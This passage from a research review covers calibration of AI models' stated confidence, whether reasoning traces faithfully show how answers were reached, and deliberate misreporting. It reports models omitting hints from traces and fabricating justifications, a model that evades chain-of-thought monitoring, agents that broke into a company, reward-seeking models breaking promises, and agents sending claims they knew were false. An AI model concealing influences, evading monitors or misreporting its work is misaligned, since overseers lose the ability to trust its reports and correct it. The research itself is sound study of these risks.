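The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% each time scores 0.1875.

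Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test. Brier scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration. The study also ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, which is a better test of reasoning than comparing reasoning models with chat models. Its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. Raising the effort from low to standard therefore seemed to help, but raising it further did not.

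Results for models released later in 2026 depend heavily on the task. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found good calibration on 99 trivia questions, with an ECE of 0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.029 for DeepSeek Flash. The AUROCs were 0.937 and 0.956. But the models made only eight and nine errors, so these estimates are rough.

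The study also shows that such measurements are sensitive to marking errors and to the wording of the request. Automatic marking had counted several right answers as wrong, which makes a model look overconfident. Correcting the marks and dropping one disputed question raised accuracy from 88% to 92% for Sonnet and from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek. Meyer and colleagues then asked for confidence in the same answers again, using equivalent wording, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. A user who checks every answer below 80% would check different answers depending on how they phrased the request.

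*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that answer questions from evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% were correct, whether the evidence was easy to find or buried. Because Sol's confidence hardly varied, it can do little to help users decide which answers to check. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

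The largest gap comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. They removed eight that were already solved, including two the model had solved while preparing the list, and five with faulty wording, leaving 87. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. A forecast of 50% for every problem would have given a better Brier score.

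Even so, the forecasts were informative. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved three of the eight problems it had rated between 80% and 89%, against two of the 42 it had rated between 50% and 59%. A mathematician could use the forecasts to choose which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which is a different task from judging a finished answer. Selecting problems with high forecasts probably also widened the gap between forecasts and results, because even if a model's forecasts are too high as often as too low, keeping only the high ones keeps more of the overestimates.

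### Numbers, words and internal probabilities

A model can express confidence as a number or in words such as "probably" or "certainly". Confidence can also be measured inside a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. When the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as a measure of confidence. Users of commercial models usually cannot see these probabilities.

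Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated numerical confidence with internal confidence in 30 publicly available models. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, they asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 and calculated the internal probability of the chosen option. The correlation between the two across individual questions averaged only 0.135. It rose to 0.48 when both measures were averaged for each combination of task, model and prompt, but a user deciding whether to accept a particular answer needs the two to correspond on individual questions.

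Part of the explanation is that the stated scores often clustered around a few high values, so they did little to distinguish one answer from another. Adding remarks that expressed an attitude, such as approval or criticism, could also raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal probability.

A gap between a model's stated confidence and its internal probability for an answer does not show that the model is concealing its real confidence, because the internal probability can also be wrong. Michael and colleagues compared the two in GPT-4o and two Llama models and found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated. The models had written out their reasoning before answering, and once a model has written "therefore the answer is C", C becomes almost certain as the next token, however weak the reasoning was.

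It is less clear what accuracy would mean for confidence expressed in words. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose that "I am confident" should mean the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. This standard requires the wording to match the model's internal state, which is easier than matching the truth. It does not establish whether users would read the words that way. A model could meet the standard and still be confidently wrong. When Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each question, four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight recurred every time, so confident wording would be appropriate for those errors under Yona and colleagues' standard.

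Yona and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the studies they review, AUROCs for factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers. It would lose about 28% of them at an AUROC of 0.85, and less than 5% only at 0.95 or more. They conjecture that models may be unable to separate truth from error perfectly, and recommend expressing doubt instead of withholding answers. The AUROCs near 0.95 in Meyer and colleagues' test suggest that easy trivia may be an exception, though that result is based on 17 errors.

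### Why training may cause overconfidence

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The resulting base model is often well calibrated in its internal probabilities. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4, which show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before this further training and less closely afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference in stated confidence, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for their instruction-trained counterparts.

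One proposed cause is the preferences of human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard part of this later training, raters compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), drawing on earlier research, argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If they do, a model would learn to sound confident whether or not its answers were right. Michael and colleagues suggest the same cause but did not test it.

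Kalai and colleagues put more weight on grading. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$, so guessing beats abstaining on average unless the guess is certain to be wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so training a model to do well on them trains it to guess. Kalai and colleagues also asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it was known, and got three different wrong dates.

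Their remedy for tests is to announce a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and a model should answer only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that they do not separate the effect of incentives from that of ignorance by experiment. Their argument also explains guessing better than it explains inflated percentages. Right-or-wrong scoring ignores stated confidence, so it gives a model no reason to state 95% instead of 60%, though it also doesn't correct a model that does.

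### A reward that makes honest confidence pay

To correct stated confidence, the reward has to depend on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give 1 point for a right answer and subtract the squared error of the stated probability, which is the Brier score for that answer. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated probability. The reward is

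$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the penalty is $(1-q)^2$ with probability $p$ and $q^2$ with probability $1-p$. The expected reward is therefore

$$\begin{aligned}E[R]&=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2\\&=2pq-q^2\\&=p^2-(q-p)^2\end{aligned}$$

The squared term $(q-p)^2$ can only reduce the reward, and it disappears when $q=p$. Stating the true probability is therefore the best policy, and overstating it costs as much as understating it by the same amount. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

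| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong scoring | With the Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

When the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for a right answer, the Brier penalty alone would let a model get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

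Some scoring rules that reward honest probabilities cannot replace the Brier score. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and with it an honest answer at 50% confidence has an expected reward of $0.5+\ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, which is less than the zero earned by a deliberately false answer with 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the expected reward for an honest answer is $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. Since $p^2$ is never negative, this reward does not discourage guessing, but it does encourage the model to attach a low probability to a poor guess.

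### What calibration training achieved

Damani and colleagues tried this reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many of the answers would be uncertain. They tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

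| | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, the Brier penalty almost eliminated calibration error with little loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to the new tasks, where stated confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points on average. Discrimination on the new tasks also improved. The AUROC was 0.68 with the Brier penalty and 0.50, no better than chance, with the right-or-wrong reward. Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern. The ECE on mathematics was 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.10 with the Brier penalty, and on other tasks it was 0.49 and 0.25.

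Human raters' preference for assured answers cannot be the only cause of overconfidence, because right-or-wrong training (middle row) involved no human raters and still worsened calibration on new tasks. On the trained task, the ECE fell, but accuracy had risen by 23 points and the AUROC was still only 0.50.

Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt did. Prompting the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an ECE of 0.09 even without such an analysis. On new tasks, it still sometimes gave high probabilities to several answers when only one could be right.

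*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this method. It starts from the same combination of correctness and Brier score, but uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as the confidence it states with its answer. Damani and colleagues' results come from one small model and do not show how far the gains would carry over to a much larger one. The reward also needs a known right answer for every training question. Such answers are easy to get for trivia and mathematics, but much harder for open-ended work, such as an agent's claim to have finished a long task.

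## Tests of models: do reasoning traces show how the answer was reached?

The reasoning trace that a model writes before it answers may reflect all, some or none of the computation behind the answer, which takes place in the model's internal states. Researchers can check a stated probability against an answer key, but they have no such key for a trace. They therefore test faithfulness indirectly, either by planting a known influence in the question and checking whether the trace mentions it, or by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

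### The hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the first kind of test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model's answer has moved to the one in the hint.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

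The result is a rate:

$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{cases where the answer moved and the trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{cases where the answer moved}}$$

Suppose a model answers A, then answers C to the same question when told that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the second trace gives only scientific reasons for C, it leaves out the professor's opinion, which apparently changed the answer.

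Turpin and colleagues introduced the method of adding cues to prompts and checking whether models' explanations mention them in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young, their cues included attributing an answer to an authority and arranging the answers to worked examples in a positional pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

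Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they often made up false justifications. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Chen and colleagues concluded that reading traces can flag undesired behaviour but cannot rule it out.

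### Rates by hint and by model

Young asked 498 exam and graduate-level science questions with hints of the same six types. The five types that added text to the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to decide whether a trace acknowledged the hint. In the main one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, any trace with a telltale phrase, such as "professor believes", counted as acknowledging the hint, and a panel of three other models judged the rest. Overall, 69.7% of traces acknowledged the hint by the first method and 82.6% by the second.

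| What the hint says about the wrong answer | Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list it as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

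For the professor's opinion, the rate is either about half or nearly all, depending on the method. This is probably because a model can mention the professor and then argue for the same answer as though it had reached it independently. The phrase search counts such a trace as faithful, but a judge looking for dependence on the opinion may not. A reader would at least learn from the trace that the professor's opinion was in the prompt.

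| Model | Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
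| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

Model size explains little of this variation. QwQ and the larger OLMo model both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates under the Sonnet judge differ by 25 points. The ranking also depends on the method, since Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh under one and first under the other.

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 75% in Young's. Young attributes the higher rate to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. It can also depend on whether the hints are helpful or harmful. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

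People who read only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but final answers are usually shorter than traces and serve a different purpose, so the omissions may not be concealment.

### Do models notice the hints they leave out?

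*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models and reported a much lower figure, with hints mentioned in only 20.7% of trials. Rates ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 57% for Qwen3-235B, which had only 57 trials across all conditions. But Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. A trace isn't unfaithful for leaving out a hint that didn't affect the answer, so these figures aren't comparable with Young's or Chen and colleagues'.

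Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints. They said yes in 99.4% of cases, and Mehta concludes that they had deliberately left the hints out. This is weak evidence, because the question suggests that there was a hint and models tend to go along with such suggestions. When Mehta instructed models to look for hints in questions that had none, they reported finding one 68.2% of the time. The published counts also conflict. They include 317 cases in which a model followed a hint, did not mention it and then denied noticing it, but the reported confirmation rates allow only about 33 denials.

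Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate at which they mentioned hints by only 1.1 points, which could be chance. Instructing them to check for hints and report them raised the rate to between 85% and 100%, but also led to the false reports. In a separate comparison, the same instruction reduced accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and made models more likely to follow the misleading hints, though Mehta did not use matched questions across the conditions. On this evidence, asking a model to list its influences will give users a fuller list without making it more reliable.

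The two studies also differ on which hints go unmentioned. In Mehta's comparison of seven hint types, the opinion of a user who is "usually correct" was mentioned in 43.6% of trials, slightly more often than hidden tags (40.0%). In Young's study, the professor's opinion was mentioned much less often than the tags, according to the Sonnet judge. Users' opinions had the strongest effect on answers in Mehta's test, with models adopting the suggested wrong answer 45.5% of the time.

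### Editing the trace

The second method tests whether the answer depends on the trace. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased their steps, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, they also found that traces seemed less faithful in larger and more capable models.

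In their version of the test, Jia and Mu (2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*) took questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The altered step might contain a changed number or claim that a wrong option was clearly right. The model could then ignore the change, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Asking for the answer in a new message would have been easier, but the model could then have worked it out again from the question.

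For Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, the results varied with how hard the questions were for it:

| Question set | Accuracy without alteration | Altered traces that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

This comparison is flawed because only the mathematics questions had altered numbers, while the other sets had altered wording. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations. Altered wording misled the model in 6.5% of cases on school mathematics, and altered numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on the harder arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. Difficulty mattered far more than the type of alteration. The pattern also appeared in a Llama model but was weaker in a small DeepSeek reasoning model, which rarely followed the altered steps.

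A model that recovers may have ignored the change to its trace, or it may have read the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu could not reliably tell which had happened. The share of recovered traces classed as ignoring the change ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded the instructions to the judging model. The finding about wrong answers does not depend on that wording.

Jia and Mu see two problems with monitoring traces. On easy tasks the trace has little bearing on the answer, and on hard tasks errors spread before a monitor can intervene. The second problem matters less for a person who reads the whole trace before accepting the answer, because they can still find a wrong step that led to a wrong answer. Task ease may also explain Lanham and colleagues' result for larger models, since the same tasks are easier for a more capable model, which therefore needs the trace less.

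### Sufficient, complete and necessary

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, divide faithfulness into three properties. If $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the trace and $A$ the answer, they are:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{sufficient:}&\quad H(A\mid C)\ \text{is low}\\ \text{complete:}&\quad I(P;A\mid C)\approx 0\\ \text{necessary:}&\quad A\ \text{depends causally on}\ C\end{aligned}$$

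$H(A\mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace, and $I(P;A\mid C)$ is how much of that uncertainty the prompt would remove. A trace is therefore sufficient if a reader could work out the answer from it, and complete if the prompt influences the answer only through the trace. It is necessary if changing it would change the answer, which only an experiment such as Jia and Mu's can establish. For example, a model that writes "17 × 3 = 51" and answers 51 has produced a sufficient trace, but it might have given the same answer without writing anything.

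Jia and colleagues checked several measures of these properties against a hint test. In that test, Qwen3-8B acknowledged 89.4% of the hints that changed its answer, and a larger DeepSeek model acknowledged 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on most of the measures. The DeepSeek model scored as more faithful on one measure of necessity, which records how far the answer probabilities shift when the model has no access to its trace.

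The three properties can all hold even if the trace does not mention the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument that ends "so the answer is C", and the model then takes its answer from that argument. The trace determines the answer, the prompt has no further effect on it, and altering the argument would change it, but the reader still doesn't learn that the professor's opinion influenced the argument.

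Researchers dispute what hint tests measure. Zaman and Srivastava, in a 2026 paper that Exame describes, showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were classed as faithful by other measures. Their objection to the test is sound if faithfulness means that the written steps produced the answer. It is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to trust the answer, who needs to know if the argument was written to fit a hint such as a professor's opinion.

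### Are the important-looking steps the ones that matter?

Even when a trace as a whole affects the answer, most of its steps may not. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by having the model finish the problem 50 times from that point in the trace. If $V$ is the chance of reaching the original answer before a step and $Q$ is the chance after it, the step's importance is

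$$\text{advantage}=Q-V$$

In one geometry problem, a model wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first remark didn't change the chance that it would reach its final answer. The second led it to find a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were rare, though more common on hard competition problems than on easy ones. When other language models were asked to pick out the consequential steps from the text, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but far worse than the best score the data allowed. Training a model for the task helped a lot with traces that ended in a wrong answer and much less with those that ended in a right one. A step with little measured effect is not necessarily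 useless, because the model might have written an equivalent step anyway. In these tests, which used small models and mathematics problems, the wording alone was a poor guide to which steps mattered. Finding out how people respond to such text requires experiments with readers.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested whether reasoning traces show when a model settles on its answer. At each step, they used the model's internal states to estimate the probability it assigned to the right answer, and counted the model as committed if this was above 30%. They then checked whether the trace had stated that answer yet. Across nine models and seven question sets, the trace matched the internal estimate on 61.9% of steps. In the most common mismatch, the model had already committed but kept writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of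 such steps left accuracy almost unchanged. A 30% probability is a low threshold for commitment, but the results were similar with thresholds from 10% to 50%.

### The case for reading traces

Traces may be more informative where the stakes are higher. Du and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues (2025) and by the evaluation organisation METR (2025), which found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform the task. This is because a model can do only limited computation before it writes each word, so for problems that require more, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. A model can use a hint that names the answer without doing this, so hint tests may examine traces where they are least informative. Jia and Mu's results for hard questions support this argument, as do Du and colleagues'.

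Li and colleagues found that the tasks on which writing a trace helped the model most also tended to be those on which the trace was worst at showing when the model had settled on its answer. This can happen because a trace can contain steps the model needs and still give a false impression of when it decided. A user could therefore check the steps in a trace but should not treat signs of hesitation or deliberation as evidence of care.

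A partial record can also be valuable. A trace that shows the model following a leaked answer key gives the reader a good reason to reject the answer, even if most traces from such cases don't show it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, wrote that the work would have been much harder without traces, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026). Exame also reports conference papers in which a monitor with access to traces found problems it missed when given only actions.

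Giving a monitor more text does not always help. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, also reported by Exame, a monitoring model missed 19% of another model's violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI's technical report does not explain why the monitor missed more with the trace or say how many records the comparison included.

### From planted hints to ordinary use

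A hint test works because the experimenter knows the influence being tested and has the model's answer without it. An ordinary user has neither piece of information, and the influence might be a remark earlier in the conversation, the order of the options or something the model learned in training. The faithfulness rate also excludes cases where the hint had no effect, so it does not measure how often hidden influences occur. Young cites Arcuschin and colleagues, who found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, so the problem is not confined to artificial prompts. Its frequency in ordinary use remains unknown.

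Even within the experiment, a model may switch to the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by keeping only questions that the model first answered correctly, planting wrong hints, and using open-ended questions, on which the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. These steps make it clearer that the hint caused the change, but they don't make the test more like normal use.

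Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that their own stated opinion swayed the answer, and the trace does not mention it. If models disclose such influences 70% of the time, and never report one that had no effect, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{swayed}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{0.3\times 0.3}{0.3\times 0.3+0.7}\approx 0.11$$

If models disclose them only 25% of the time, the chance is still about 24%. The user cannot tell which rate applies, since published tests have found both rates for different models and hints.

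### GPT-6 Astra and later models

These rates may also not carry over to newer models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. Astra's system card, quoted by Gizmodo, called the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease".

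OpenAI added that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. Those tests therefore measure what the model can do more than what it does for ordinary users. But OpenAI said it took the trend seriously and that developers needed ways to audit models other than reading their traces.

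Some outside experts worried more about the precedent Astra might set. Press reports said that it used looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation without written steps. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety researchers feared other companies would copy and extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

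Later evidence supports this. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models reason without a trace and how well they control what they write in one. Better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers consider both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

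Training may reverse some of the decline. Jia and colleagues trained small models in a way that reinforced the route through the trace more than the direct route from prompt to answer, and the models' shortcuts became more visible in their traces. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead added a training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's output. Monitorability improved in all three models whose traces had become less informative. Monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses from models without that problem. However, the reward does not require a trace to name what influenced it, so a one-sided argument that leads clearly to its conclusion could still score well.

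## Tests of models: deliberate misreporting of ability and conduct

Suppose a coding agent, a model that uses software tools to do tasks, tells its user that all the tests passed when two failed. If the agent never opened the test log, its report is an error. If it read about the two failures and still reported success, the report may be strategic deception. Strategic deception requires that the system represent the truth, say something else, and do so to serve a goal, such as getting the user to accept the work. Both reports mislead the user equally, but they call for different remedies. An agent that skipped the log needs a better procedure, but one that misreports what it read may also misreport the procedure it followed.

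Researchers can usually show that a statement is false, but the other two conditions are harder to establish. To test what a system represents as true, they ask it the same question in a neutral setting or search its reasoning trace. To test whether a falsehood serves a goal, they change the system's incentives and check whether its reports change too.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested models from the development of OpenAI's o3 while varying what they believed would be rewarded. In one version, the model believed that its grader rewarded finished tasks while the company's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, it believed that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership demanded finished tasks. In a coding exercise, a copy from late in training broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, much less often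 than when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks. Its behaviour also depended on these beliefs in a task where it had to report falsified numbers to succeed. Simple error would not explain this pattern. The result also means that a model may keep its promises in a test only because it infers that someone is grading its honesty.

Deception and error can be hard to tell apart within a single trace. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents whose instructions created a conflict between honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false and later sent it anyway. Eighteen of them first reasoned their way out of the doubt, and 12 of those came to treat the false claim as true. Whether those 12 were deceptive depends on whether one judges by the start of the trace or the end. Other messages contained events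 that the agents had made up without first acknowledging it, so one cannot determine from the traces whether the agents internally represented the truth. Adding a paragraph requesting honesty to the instructions did not resolve the conflict.

### Honesty apart from accuracy

A model that gives a wrong answer may have no better one, so a test of factual accuracy cannot measure honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate the two by comparing a model's statement under pressure, $S$, with its belief, $B$, and its belief with the truth, $T$:

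$$\text{lie: } S\neq B,\qquad\qquad \text{inaccuracy: } B\neq T$$

They use "belief" to mean an answer that the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. This definition leaves open whether models believe things as people do.

The benchmark by Ren and colleagues has 1,500 examples. Each pairs a proposition, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%", with a human-written prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. Ren and colleagues also ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral wording, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. A judge model identifies the position each reply takes, and a program compares the positions. If the neutral answers conflict, Ren and colleagues treat the model as having no belief about the proposition. They do not count its reply under pressure as a lie in that case, or when the reply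 is evasive.

The actual poverty rate was 11.4%, so there are four possible outcomes when the model has a belief and takes a position:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

In the last row the model lies by saying something true, which a check of its statement against the facts would miss.

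*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK. In one, the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. Others prompt the model to invent statistics or produce disinformation, or test whether it will stand by a falsehood it has already told.

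Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. The table gives the rates of lying for ten of them, from lowest to highest.

| Model | Examples in which it lied |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% |
| o3-mini | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |

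A model with a low rate of lying may still often fail to answer honestly. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of examples, so even Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question, refused or lacked a consistent belief in at least 27% of them.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Part of the decline in honesty may come from the method, which can count a model as lying only if its answers are consistent, and larger models give consistent answers more often. Still, the result does not support the hope that greater knowledge will make models honest.

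Ren and colleagues checked their automatic labels against hand labels for 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement had been a lie. Its replies matched the automatic labels in 83.6% of cases. This is fairly good evidence that the model represented the truth while saying something else. The evidence that its falsehoods served a goal is weaker, because Ren and colleagues built the intention to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and MASK mostly concerns facts about the world, not the model's own reliability.

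### Do models behave differently in tests?

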